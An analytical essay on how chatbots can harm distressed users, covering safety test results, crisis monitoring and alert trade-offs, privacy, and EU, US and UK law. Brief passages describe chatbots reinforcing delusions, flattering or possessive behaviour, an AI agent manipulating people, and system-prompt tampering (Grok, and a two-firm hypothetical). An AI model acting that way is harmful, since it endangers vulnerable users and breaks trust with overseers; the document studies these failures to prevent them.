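By late 2026, OpenAI had combined most of the controls that carry over: safety training, classifiers, limits for minors, transfers to safer models, and behaviour tests before release. Its most detailed results are for the October 2025 update to GPT-5, which it estimated made replies that fell short of its standards 65% to 80% less common in real use, depending on the problem. In difficult conversations, clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o.

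In the automated tests of difficult conversations about mental health, the share of replies that met OpenAI's standards rose from 27% to 92%, so unsatisfactory replies fell by 89%. The clinicians found a fall of only 39% for the same kind of problem. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the automated test used an earlier GPT-5 as its baseline, but the gap is a reason for caution about results that only a program has graded. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable, so the standard is uncertain.

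According to Peart and colleagues, Anthropic has reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1. When Common Sense Media (2026) tested Claude with accounts representing teenagers, Claude displayed crisis resources and kept doing so when testers pushed back or tried to change the subject.

Outside tests of other models have had mixed results. Quinn reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate sent 120 risky prompts each to GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o, and received harmful content in 53% of GPT-5's replies and 43% of GPT-4o's. With so few prompts, that gap could easily be chance. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, ran a much larger test that simulated more than 50,000 conversations. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that the test found leading models had become far less likely to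 encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions, but most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note when the user's distress should have been apparent.

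## Monitoring conversations for danger and its cost in privacy

Even a well-designed chatbot will sometimes talk to people who need more help than it can give. The company can involve a human only if it notices the danger, which requires examining what users write. A lonely teenager may have told the chatbot things that nobody else knows. Encryption and access limits help keep those secrets private, but monitoring meant to protect the teenager exposes them to software and sometimes to people.

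### From a message to a phone call

Suppose the teenager writes that they have decided how they would end their life. A classifier scores the conversation's suicide risk at, say, 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system raises an alert because the score is above the company's threshold of 0.8. A threshold of 0.6 would catch more people in danger, but it would also flag more people who are joking, writing a story or worrying about a friend.

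OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists among the company's detection tools. The company also looks for warning signs across long conversations. This could help it notice the teenager's slow decline, but it requires analysing more of what they have written.

The first response can be automatic. ChatGPT may give the user a helpline number, suggest a professional or a trusted person, or urge them to seek emergency help. The user loses little privacy because nobody else learns anything, but ChatGPT does not always respond this way. Bonifacic reports that Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT with 201 messages that three child psychiatrists thought should trigger a crisis response. ChatGPT for Teens gave a hotline number in 23% of cases, compared with 33% for the version that teenagers used before.

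Trained staff then read the flagged conversation in context, under confidentiality rules. If a parent has linked their account to the teenager's, OpenAI may notify the parent about signs of acute distress, and aims to do so within an hour of the message. The parent learns only what they need to support the teenager and cannot read the conversation. According to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*, parents also receive notices when a teenager with a linked account breaks ChatGPT's rules on violence.

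OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult user nominate one other adult, who has a week to accept. If the system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team then aims to review the case in less than an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in. The message includes no details from the chat.

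OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people. According to CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, OpenAI said in 2025 that, out of respect for users' privacy, it did not automatically refer self-harm cases to the police. The company's April 2026 policy still mentions the police only in connection with harm to others.

It is unclear how reliably the alerts to parents work. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts without triggering an alert. The Los Angeles Times article *ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) mentions a handful of alerts. OpenAI replied that much of the testing may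 have finished before the parental controls were fully active, and Bonifacic reports that alerts may take a few hours to start working after a parent links the accounts. The system may therefore do better on established accounts. But a parent who links the accounts because of an immediate worry could receive no alerts for the first few hours, when they may need them most.

### Estimating who is under 18

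A sixteen-year-old can enter a false date of birth, so OpenAI also estimates users' ages. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists signals such as the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and the age of the account. The technology site Android Authority reports that the system treats a user as under 18 when their age is unclear. This default protects children, but it means adults may have to prove their age.

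An adult does this through an outside company, Persona, by taking a live selfie, uploading a government identity document, or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. A breach at OpenAI would therefore not expose the selfies or documents, but a breach at Persona could expose any it had not yet deleted.

OpenAI stops predicting a person's age once they have verified it, so some adults can avoid the prediction by accepting the intrusion of verification instead. OpenAI doesn't offer verification to accounts it already classes as adult, though their owners can object to the prediction by email. It may also mistake a teenager for an adult if their habits look adult, and the teenager may then lose the extra protections. This mistake is harder to discover than the reverse because the teenager has little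 reason to complain.

### Why most alerts may be wrong

Suppose one million people use a chatbot in a week and 0.15% of them are at risk of suicide, matching OpenAI's estimate of the share of users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose too that the classifier has a *sensitivity* of 90%, meaning it raises an alert for 90% of the people at risk, and that it raises a false alarm for 1% of everyone else.

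People at risk = 1,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,500

True alerts = 1,500 × 0.90 = 1,350

False alerts = 998,500 × 0.01 = 9,985

Share of alerts that are right = 1,350 ÷ (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12%

The classifier would be fairly good by most standards, but it misses 150 people at risk, and about seven in eight of its alerts concern someone who is not at risk. False alerts are this common because people who are not at risk outnumber those who are by more than 600 to one, so even 1% of them is a large group.

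The company can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but it will then miss more people. The table shows how this trade-off might work. The second row uses the assumptions above, and the others are invented.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | True alerts | People missed | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 5% | 1,455 | 45 | 49,925 | 3% |
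| Medium | 90% | 1% | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 12% |
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 900 | 600 | about 1,000 | 47% |
| Very high | 30% | 0.01% | 450 | 1,050 | about 100 | 82% |

Human review can remove many false alarms. If reviewers kept 90% of the true alerts from the medium threshold and dismissed 95% of the false ones, 1,215 true alerts and about 500 false ones would remain, so 71% of the remaining alerts would be correct. But the reviewers would miss another 135 people in danger and would read the private conversations of nearly 10,000 people who were not in danger.

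Reviewing alerts also takes a lot of staff. A service with 700 million weekly users would produce about 7.9 million alerts a week at the medium threshold. At ten minutes per alert, the company would need about 33,000 full-time reviewers. A company with a small team must therefore set a much higher threshold, limit the service to users who enrol, or review only some of the alerts.

False alarms also add up. If each week were independent, an ordinary user with a 1% weekly chance of a false alarm would have a 41% chance of at least one in a year. In practice, alerts would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as crime novelists, nurses and teenagers who make dark jokes.

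Waiting for a pattern before sending an alert should reduce false alarms from a single odd search. Business Standard's *OpenAI to alert 'Trusted Contact' if it detects potential self-harm risk* reports that Meta's Instagram alerts parents when a teenager repeatedly searches for suicide or self-harm. However, the company has to keep a record of earlier searches, and a teenager in immediate danger may search only once.

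### What each mistake costs

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the company does next. Showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it is a small annoyance, but an unnecessary message to a parent could start a painful argument or reveal something that the teenager was not ready to discuss. If a company sent the police for every alert in the worked example, about seven in eight visits would be to people who were not at risk. The company should therefore require much stronger evidence before contacting the police than before showing a helpline number.

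Missing a real danger can lead to deaths. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of a user who had described gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the posts, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026). In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI said it closed the account but did not find "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for telling the police. In February 2026, the user allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

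In this case, the software and the process that brought the posts to human reviewers both worked, but the company decided not to act on what the reviewers read. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal, says that employees had wanted to alert the authorities. A more accurate classifier would not have settled this disagreement between the employees and the company.

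OpenAI later adopted looser criteria for reporting accounts. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises Canada tighter safety protocols*, an OpenAI vice president said the company would have reported the account under the new rules. Its current policy allows for the possibility that someone is planning violence even if they never mention a target, a method and a time together.

Deciding whether to alert the police is harder than it looks in hindsight. Mint describes a Texas teenager who role-played a school shooting with ChatGPT for hours and uploaded pictures of himself with a gun and a map of his school. OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the police, and employees know of no violence by him since. That does not prove the decision was right, because a dangerous person may not act for years, or ever.

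OpenAI had argued internally that reporting too many users would cause harm, including distress to young people and their families when police arrive unannounced. It has since referred many more. Mint reports that the company used to make about 15 to 30 referrals a year. It made over 200 in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for that figure. If the two figures count the same thing, OpenAI now makes referrals at more than 25 times its old rate. Neither figure shows how many referrals prevented violence and how many sent police to a harmless person's home. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, which would be much more useful if it included the known mistakes.

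### Watching the chatbot instead of the user

Some of these problems arise because the company is trying to work out a user's state of mind. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) propose monitoring the chatbot's behaviour instead. They argue that a company can observe what its chatbot writes but cannot directly observe psychological harm, because that harm depends on the user's circumstances and may develop over many conversations.

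They chose eight behaviours. In four of them the chatbot claims to be conscious, to have lived a human life, to have a physical body or to feel emotions. In the other four it does one of the following:

- It suggests that it needs the user to stay or come back.
- It presents itself as better than human relationships or as a substitute for them.
- It promises to agree with the user or defend their decisions whatever happens.
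- It helps the user to spy on someone or violate their privacy in other ways.

To build training data, Akpinar and colleagues had a language model write messages designed to provoke each behaviour and other models answer them. A judge model checked 47,062 replies three times for each of the eight behaviours, and the majority decision became the label. Only 2.7% of the labels were positive. One person then labelled a selected sample of 644 replies and agreed with the judge on 92.4% of the labels. This agreement shows that the definitions are fairly clear, but not that the behaviours cause harm.

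The best detector worked in two steps. A small, cheap model picked out suspicious replies, then a more expensive language model checked only those, and the system flagged a reply only if both agreed. On the test data, 86% of its flags were right on average across the eight behaviours, and it found 76% of the real cases. It was weakest at recognising claims of emotion. The first step avoided 73% of the calls to the language model on the test data, and 97.1% on WildChat, a large collection of ordinary conversations in which the behaviours are rarer.

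The researchers also tried the detector on the delusional conversations in Moore and colleagues' *DelusionEval*, where it flagged 14.9% of the replies. Once the chatbot had shown one of the behaviours, its next reply was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to show the same one, depending on the behaviour. They left out privacy violations, which were too rare to measure. The repetition supports their view that a run of flags is more informative than a single one.

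Their WildChat results need more caution. They report that the two-step detector flagged 1.5% of replies, while the judge alone flagged only 0.4%. But the two-step detector flags a reply only if the judge agrees, so it should never flag more than the judge does. Repeated runs may differ slightly, but a gap this large suggests that at least one of the figures is wrong.

Monitoring the chatbot's replies instead of users' messages protects privacy in two ways. Engineers do not have to label users' confessions to train the detector, and the flags record the chatbot's behavior instead of creating a list of people who seem suicidal. Akpinar and colleagues also recommend testing the detector on synthetic or research conversations so that staff need not routinely read live ones. False alarms also do less harm, because flagging a chatbot's claim to have feelings does not lead anyone to contact a user's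 parent.

Storing only the flagged replies, without the users' messages, protects privacy only partially, because replies often repeat what the user wrote. A reply that begins "I'm sorry your father hit you" reveals a great deal on its own. The company would need to protect flagged replies almost as carefully as whole conversations.

The approach would also miss much of the teenager's case. Replika's remark that a user didn't need anyone else would presumably count as replacing human relationships, but none of the eight behaviours covers agreeing that school is pointless or failing to suggest help. The researchers say that their list is not exhaustive and that nobody should use the flags to judge particular users. The detector could help during a staged release by showing that an update has made a chatbot more possessive, but it could not identify a teenager in immediate danger.

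### What users believe about their privacy

Many people who confide in chatbots do not know what happens to their conversations. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2025), presented at the USENIX Security Symposium, reports interviews with 21 US adults who used a general-purpose chatbot for mental health support at least once a month. The researchers left the word "privacy" out of their recruitment materials to avoid attracting people who were unusually concerned about it.

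Seven of the 21 participants believed that laws such as the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protected their conversations. HIPAA applies to certain healthcare providers and the businesses that work with them, and most chatbot companies are neither. One participant assumed that the terms she had accepted promised the same confidentiality as the agreements she had signed with therapists. Seventeen had only vague ideas about how companies stored or used their data, and 13 said they never read privacy policies.

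Kwesi and colleagues found that some people considered emotional disclosures less sensitive than financial details. One man discussed struggles with his weight that he did not want to burden his wife with, but thought his life was too dull to interest a hacker. The researchers call this "intangible vulnerability". People who underestimate the value of what they reveal may not protect it or think about who else could read it.

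The interviews took place in 2024, before Trusted Contact existed, and 21 people recruited online cannot show how common these beliefs are. But their answers show that a company cannot assume users knowingly accepted monitoring just because they clicked "agree". Nine participants wanted chatbots to detect conversations about mental health automatically and offer privacy warnings or temporary chats. The same kind of classifier that triggers an alert could therefore also trigger a warning about who might read the conversation, before the user says more.

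### Objections and how far the replies succeed

A system that looks for suicidal users has to check every user. In the worked example, it checks 998,500 people who are not at risk to find 1,500 who are. Al-Sibai, writing for the news site Futurism, described public anger in 2025 when OpenAI disclosed that it scanned conversations and might refer threats to the police. A defender can reply that only software examines most conversations. That difference matters, but a company that has built such a system could later use it to look for other things, perhaps at a government's demand.

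Running the classifier on the user's own phone would protect privacy better. It could recognise a suicidal message and display a helpline number without telling the company the result. But if the chatbot runs on the company's servers, the phone still has to send the message there, so only the alert stays private. Staff also could not review the alert or contact anyone unless the phone reported it.

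Monitoring might also discourage people from confiding in a chatbot. One woman told Kwesi and colleagues that she felt safer discussing trauma with ChatGPT because it was not a person who would judge her. She might feel differently if she knew that an employee could read her messages. Ten of the 21 participants already withheld or disguised details. One asked the chatbot to treat her problems as those of a 65-year-old woman in a book. A disguise like this could lead a classifier to mistake a real crisis for fiction. If monitoring makes more people withhold or disguise details, it will become less accurate for the people it is meant to protect.

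Clear explanations and limited notifications partly address the privacy problem. Trusted Contact warns the user before staff decide whether to send a message, and it doesn't share the conversation with the contact. Users may accept this more readily than a secret process, but it still involves a human reviewer. None of these studies measured how many people would stop confiding, so we don't yet know whether monitoring would help more people than it would discourage from confiding.

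Records of alerts create another danger because a thief could use them to identify people in crisis immediately, without having to search millions of ordinary conversations for secrets. Encryption, strict access limits and short retention reduce this risk considerably, and security engineers already know how to provide them. But if a company deletes records quickly, it may lose earlier conversations it needs to recognise a slow decline, and a family may lose the chance to find out what happened. Letting users save their own copy would help, but the company would still have to choose how long to keep its own records.

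Most of the interviewees (13) worried that employers, insurers or other third parties would obtain their conversations, which even perfect protection against thieves would not prevent. Five mentioned hacking or data breaches. A company can respond with purpose limitation, promising to use alerts only for safety and never for advertising or sale. Users would have to trust the company to keep that promise or rely on a regulator to enforce it.

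Involving other people can also make matters worse. By default, OpenAI does not refer suicide cases to the police. This avoids frightening police visits to people who have threatened nobody, but if a suicidal adult has no trusted contact and ignores the helpline number, the company may have no one to call.

Consent works best for adults who can choose a trusted person while they are well. It helps people less if they have nobody to choose, like the participant who told Kwesi and colleagues that she had no friends and her family did not understand her problems. An abusive partner might also pressure a user into choosing the partner as their contact. OpenAI lets users change or remove the contact at any time, but the partner may be watching what they do.

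The sixteen-year-old has even less choice. An alert can reach a parent only if the accounts are linked, and the parent may be contributing to the teenager's distress. A company could let teenagers and parents agree on another adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, to receive alerts as well. The company would still need a reviewer who could recognise when telling the parent might be dangerous, and that reviewer would have to read more of the conversation.

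## How standards and laws divide the work

Governments and standards bodies mostly treat injury to a chatbot's user as a safety matter, or regulate it without using the words "safety" or "security". They treat it as a security matter only when an attack or a security weakness leads to it. But some of the newer laws borrow methods from security.

### NIST's separate definitions

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system, with "safe" and "secure and resilient" as separate items. A safe system should not, "under defined conditions", endanger human life, health, property or the environment. A secure system can maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorised access and use.

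By these definitions, the lonely teenager's chatbot is secure but probably unsafe. The company's best reply would be that it never defined its homework assistant as a confidant, so the teenager's use falls outside the "defined conditions". But under a third characteristic, "valid and reliable", NIST asks for systems that minimise potential harm to people even in an unexpected setting. A company that followed the whole framework could not escape responsibility for the teenager by defining the conditions narrowly.

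NIST wants organisations to treat risks of serious injury or death as the most urgent. It suggests monitoring systems in real time and being able to shut them down, modify them or have a person intervene. Security teams already do similar work when they watch for intruders, so they could contribute much to what NIST calls safety. The NIST chapter does not assign safety and security to particular teams, and it lets organisations settle conflicts between such characteristics according to their circumstances.

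NIST has also been writing more detailed guidance for cybersecurity teams. The preliminary draft of *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into securing AI systems, using AI to defend against attacks, and resisting attackers who use AI. Considerations beyond cybersecurity are outside its scope.

Some of the draft's advice might still help the teenager. The draft warns that AI output is unpredictable, and recommends guardrails, backup plans and a named human who is responsible for what an AI system does. It also advises organisations to tell users when a system is likely to make mistakes and what to do about them. However, a team following the draft would choose its guardrails to reduce cybersecurity risks, and a guardrail that stops a chatbot leaking passwords may do nothing about its gloomy replies.

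By November 2026 the project had a new name, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, where SI stands for "Super Intelligence". NIST had held three more working sessions in the spring and was still reviewing comments on the draft. The project's three areas of work were essentially unchanged, so harm to users remained outside its scope.

### The EU's AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's AI Act also treats security and safety separately. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them resistant to outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. *Law and Compliance in AI Security and Data Protection* similarly defines cybersecurity as protecting computer systems from "deliberate interference by external actors". Nobody is interfering with the teenager's chatbot, so its provider could comply with this part of the Act without changing the chatbot's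 replies.

Article 9 is more relevant to the teenager's case. It requires providers of high-risk systems to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18. But the high-risk category mainly covers uses such as recruitment, policing and medical devices, and an ordinary homework assistant or companion bot usually falls outside it. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

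Article 5 of the EU AI Act has applied since February 2025 and isn't limited to high-risk systems. It bans AI that manipulates people, or exploits weaknesses due to their age, disability or social or economic situation, if this distorts their behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A companion bot built to keep lonely children talking might break this rule. The ban would be harder to apply to a homework assistant that gradually began agreeing with an unhappy teenager, because someone would have to show that the system had exploited the teenager's age or situation and materially distorted their behaviour.

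The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital components, including some AI systems. It covers devices, software and the remote processing a product needs to work, but excludes many purely online services. Manufacturers must deal with vulnerabilities throughout a support period and warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting one. The Act set September 2026 as the start date for reporting and December 2027 for most other duties.

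The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to assess cybersecurity risks in order to limit the effects of incidents, including effects on users' health and safety. A manufacturer might have to send a warning within a day if a stranger hijacked its companion app and made it abusive, but it would not have this duty if the app became abusive without outside interference, even though the user might suffer just as much.

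### A liability law that treats weak security as a safety defect

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) connects safety and security more closely. It concerns compensation, so it does not specify which tests companies should run or which team should run them. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

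The directive treats software as a product, even when people use it over the internet or a commercial service provides it for free. OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a "software based service" may help the company in American courts, but would therefore be much less useful in Europe. The directive also treats a substantially modified product as essentially new, so a large enough update could bring an older chatbot under the new rules.

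A company could still argue that the teenager's complaint is about words. One of the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, excludes information, such as the content of e-books and media files, from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice similarly ruled under the previous directive that a newspaper was not a defective product, although a health column in it gave the time for leaving grated horseradish on the skin as two to five hours instead of minutes.

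The family could reasonably answer that a newspaper prints the same column for everyone, but a chatbot produces its reply by running software on what a particular user has written. The same recital states that software can cause damage "through its execution", and another would keep a manufacturer liable for harm if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. The family could therefore argue that the defect was in how the software behaved and that the replies were evidence of it. If courts rejected that argument, the directive would cover a chatbot that ordered the wrong medicine but perhaps not one that recommended it.

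The directive allows compensation for "medically recognised damage to psychological health". Under one of its recitals, a medical professional must certify the damage, which must affect the person's general health and could require treatment. Diagnosed depression might therefore qualify, but an evening of low mood would not. The directive is broader than the New York rule, under which the online gamblers' claims failed for lack of a physical injury.

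A leak of personal data is not enough by itself for a claim under this directive. If a thief published the teenager's conversations, the family would have to rely on data protection law. Destroyed or corrupted personal data can qualify, because someone may have to pay to restore it. The directive therefore covers loss of integrity, one part of the CIA triad, as well as injury to a person.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Several of the directive's rules would make it harder for a company to blame the teenager:

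- The court has to consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse. The directive's examples include the foreseeable behaviour of children.
- Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a line under the chat window telling people to see a doctor would not be enough.
- A company cannot use its terms of service to exclude liability.

The company could fairly reply that the public is not entitled to expect a perfect confidant. Under the directive, courts judge products by what people in general may expect, so it matters whether a court compares the chatbot with a search engine, a friend or a counsellor. Neither a better chatbot nor a later update that made this one safer would prove that it was defective. This is sensible, because a company might hesitate to repair a dangerous model if doing so automatically meant admitting fault.

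Weak cybersecurity can also make a product defective, for instance if the product fails to meet security requirements that affect safety. Suppose a stranger plants text that makes a companion bot abusive, and a user becomes seriously ill. The company could not reduce its liability by blaming the stranger if a weakness in the bot made it less safe than people are entitled to expect. The manufacturer may also be liable for failing to supply a security update that would have kept the product safe.

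The directive settles the hijacked companion bot from the earlier table of hard cases more neatly than the definitions did. Under it, the attack and the weakness are possible causes of an injury, and the company has to pay for the injury. A company that feared such claims would have a reason to make its security and safety teams investigate the case together, whether or not an attacker was involved.

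The family would still find it difficult to prove that the chatbot caused the injury. They would normally have to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but courts can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the family need only show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the injury. The directive's example is having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The company could still argue that the teenager would have become ill anyway, and it has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. That defence weakens as researchers publish more studies of chatbots harming distressed users.

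### Companion chatbot laws in California and New York

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), sets more direct requirements for companies. It applies to AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, and some video game characters and smart speakers.

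The definition depends largely on what a chatbot can do, so calling a product a homework assistant would not necessarily exclude it. The teenager's chatbot can remember them, respond sympathetically and keep them company. A company could argue that it offers only a productivity tool, but that would be hard to defend if its own records showed thousands of people discussing their loneliness.

An operator may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish details of the protocol. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them they are talking to AI, take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material, and by default remind them at least every three hours to take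 a break.

These duties resemble some that companies already have for personal data, as a comparison with the UK's data protection rules shows.

| Practice | Protecting personal data under the UK GDPR | Protecting users under SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Security measures that suit the risk | A published protocol on suicide and self-harm |
| Reporting | Notice to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | An annual count of crisis referrals and a description of the protocols |
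| Checking | Regular testing of the security measures | Evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, but no required outside audit |

An earlier version of the bill would have required regular third-party audits, with a published summary of the findings, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Operators would also have had to report how often suicidal thoughts came up, whether the user expressed them or the chatbot prompted them. The enacted law contains neither requirement. This is a serious loss, because a company can publish an impressive protocol and still run a chatbot that stops following it after two hundred messages.

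The annual reports, which begin in July 2027, will go to California's Office of Suicide Prevention and must not identify users. Operators will report how many times they referred someone to a crisis service. This number is easy to misread because an operator with a higher alert threshold would make fewer referrals, and so could seem to have fewer users in trouble while missing more of them. In the earlier example of a million users, if every alert led to a referral, the medium threshold would produce about 11,300 referrals in a week and miss 150 people at risk, while the high threshold would produce about 1,900 and miss 600.

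SB 243 also gives companies a reason to monitor conversations, but it requires a referral only when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm. If the teenager wrote for months only that school is pointless and people let you down, the law would not require a referral. The duty to prevent harmful content could apply earlier if the chatbot began to suggest suicide.

Anyone who suffers an actual injury because an operator broke the law can sue. They can ask the court to order the operator to change its behaviour, and can recover the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus legal costs. The law also preserves claims under other laws, so an operator could not defend itself against a product liability suit merely by pointing to its protocol.

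New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, also requires operators to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and self-harm and directing people to crisis services. Operators must remind adults as well as children that the companion is not human. The state's attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. This could help users who cannot afford to sue, if the attorney general learns of the problem and decides to act.

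Neither state's law makes protecting users the job of a security team. A company could give the work to trust and safety staff, doctors or engineers, as long as somebody did it. Much of it would still be familiar to security engineers, who already write response plans, test alarms and prepare reports for regulators.

### The UK institute that changed its name

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

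The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that researches the social effects of AI, criticised the decision to leave out bias. Biased systems can injure people too, for instance by giving some patients worse medical advice than others. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the renamed institute, replied that it had focused on security from the start. A public body with limited staff may also achieve more by studying a few severe dangers well. But a narrow remit works only if another body has the expertise and money to deal with the harms it leaves out.

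The teenager's case fit neither of the government's lists, because it involved no weapon, cyberattack or crime and was not a question of bias or free speech. The institute's later work shows that its name says little about what it will investigate. In 2026 it caught an AI agent trying to manipulate real people, and it investigated and reported the case even though no human attacker was behind it.

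## The argument for extending security engineering, premise by premise

Some security specialists wanted their field to protect people as well as systems long before chatbots became popular. In 2017 Alex Stamos, then Facebook's chief security officer, told the Black Hat security conference that users suffer more from abuse than from hacking. Dark Reading's *Black Hat Keynote* (2017) reports that he urged security staff to take on problems they considered outside their job, using unfamiliar tools. Goerzen and Coleman, in *Hacking Security*, describe a 2019 talk in which he showed a triangle with information security as the small tip and abuse as the wide base. He defined abuse as "the technically correct use of the products we build, to cause harm".

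The usual examples of abuse, such as trolling, involve someone who means to do harm. Nobody in the lonely teenager's case does, so extending security engineering that far takes a longer argument:

1. Serious harm to users from a chatbot's outputs is foreseeable.
2. Whoever builds a system must guard against foreseeable serious harm, whatever its cause.
3. Security methods reduce this harm.
4. Security engineers are needed to apply those methods.
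5. The gain outweighs the loss to security engineers' existing work.

The conclusion can still be stronger or weaker. Security engineers could take full responsibility for preventing human-safety harm, share their methods and incident process with whoever is responsible, or cover this harm only when an attack leads to it. The first two premises establish that the company has a duty, but assigning any of the work to security engineers requires the other three.

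### Whether companies can foresee the harm

Nobody knows how often chatbots injure their users, and many people who came to harm were unwell before they used one. But a company can foresee injuries without knowing who will be hurt or how many, just as an owner who leaves a staircase unlit can foresee that somebody will fall. OpenAI's own estimates suggest that people in danger use ChatGPT every day, and testers have repeatedly got dangerous replies from models talking to simulated users in distress.

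OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also publicly acknowledged that 2025 gave a preview of how models might affect mental health, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is hiring a new Head of Preparedness*. Fortune (2025) reported in December that the company was offering $555,000 a year, plus equity, for a "head of preparedness" whose work would include addressing harm to users' mental health.

The premise is weaker for some other products. A parcel-tracking bot may almost never get a message from a suicidal customer, and its owner could reasonably do little more than have it give a helpline number. Companion bots and general-purpose chatbots encourage long, personal conversations, so their makers can foresee much more.

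### Two firms and one harmful update

A duty to guard against harm "whatever its cause" is reasonable only if guarding means taking precautions in proportion to the danger, since a chatbot company can't prevent every injury any more than a knife maker can. Even then, the premise requires a company to treat its own mistakes as urgently as equally dangerous attacks, which it may not currently do.

Suppose two firms run identical chatbots. At one firm, an intruder with a stolen password adds a line to the chatbot's hidden instructions, telling it to agree with whatever users say about their lives. At the other, managers add the same line on the same evening because people in a trial talked to the chatbot for longer with it. Within two days, lonely teenagers using either chatbot are getting the same bleak replies.

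| Task | Hacked firm | Willing firm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the replies | Restore the old instructions at once | Restore the old instructions at once |
| Help the users | Tell them what went wrong and how to reach a person | Tell them what went wrong and how to reach a person |
| Find the cause | Learn how the intruder got in and whether they also copied conversations | Learn who approved the line, on what evidence, and whether anyone objected |
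| Prevent a repeat | Protect the accounts that can change the instructions | Change who can approve an update and what evidence they need |
| Overcome resistance | Little to overcome, since nobody at the firm wanted the line | Overrule managers who want to keep the longer conversations |

The teenagers need the same help equally quickly at both firms, because they received the same replies. The investigation, the repair and the blame should differ. The intruder deserves most of the blame at the hacked firm, though the firm is also to blame if it protected the account badly. At the willing firm, the managers chose the change themselves, and they are more to blame if they had reason to expect the harm.

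Real events resemble both firms' situations. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, gave answers that included theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an unauthorised change and reversed it. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, stop employees changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to handle bad answers that its automated systems missed.

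Two months later, xAI itself changed the instructions, telling Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased. Users accused the chatbot of tilting to the right, according to *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Both episodes were about politics, and neither report describes an injured user, but similar changes could injure people. Of xAI's new measures, review can stop a rogue employee but will not stop a change that the reviewers' bosses want. Publishing the instructions and watching for bad answers could help in either case.

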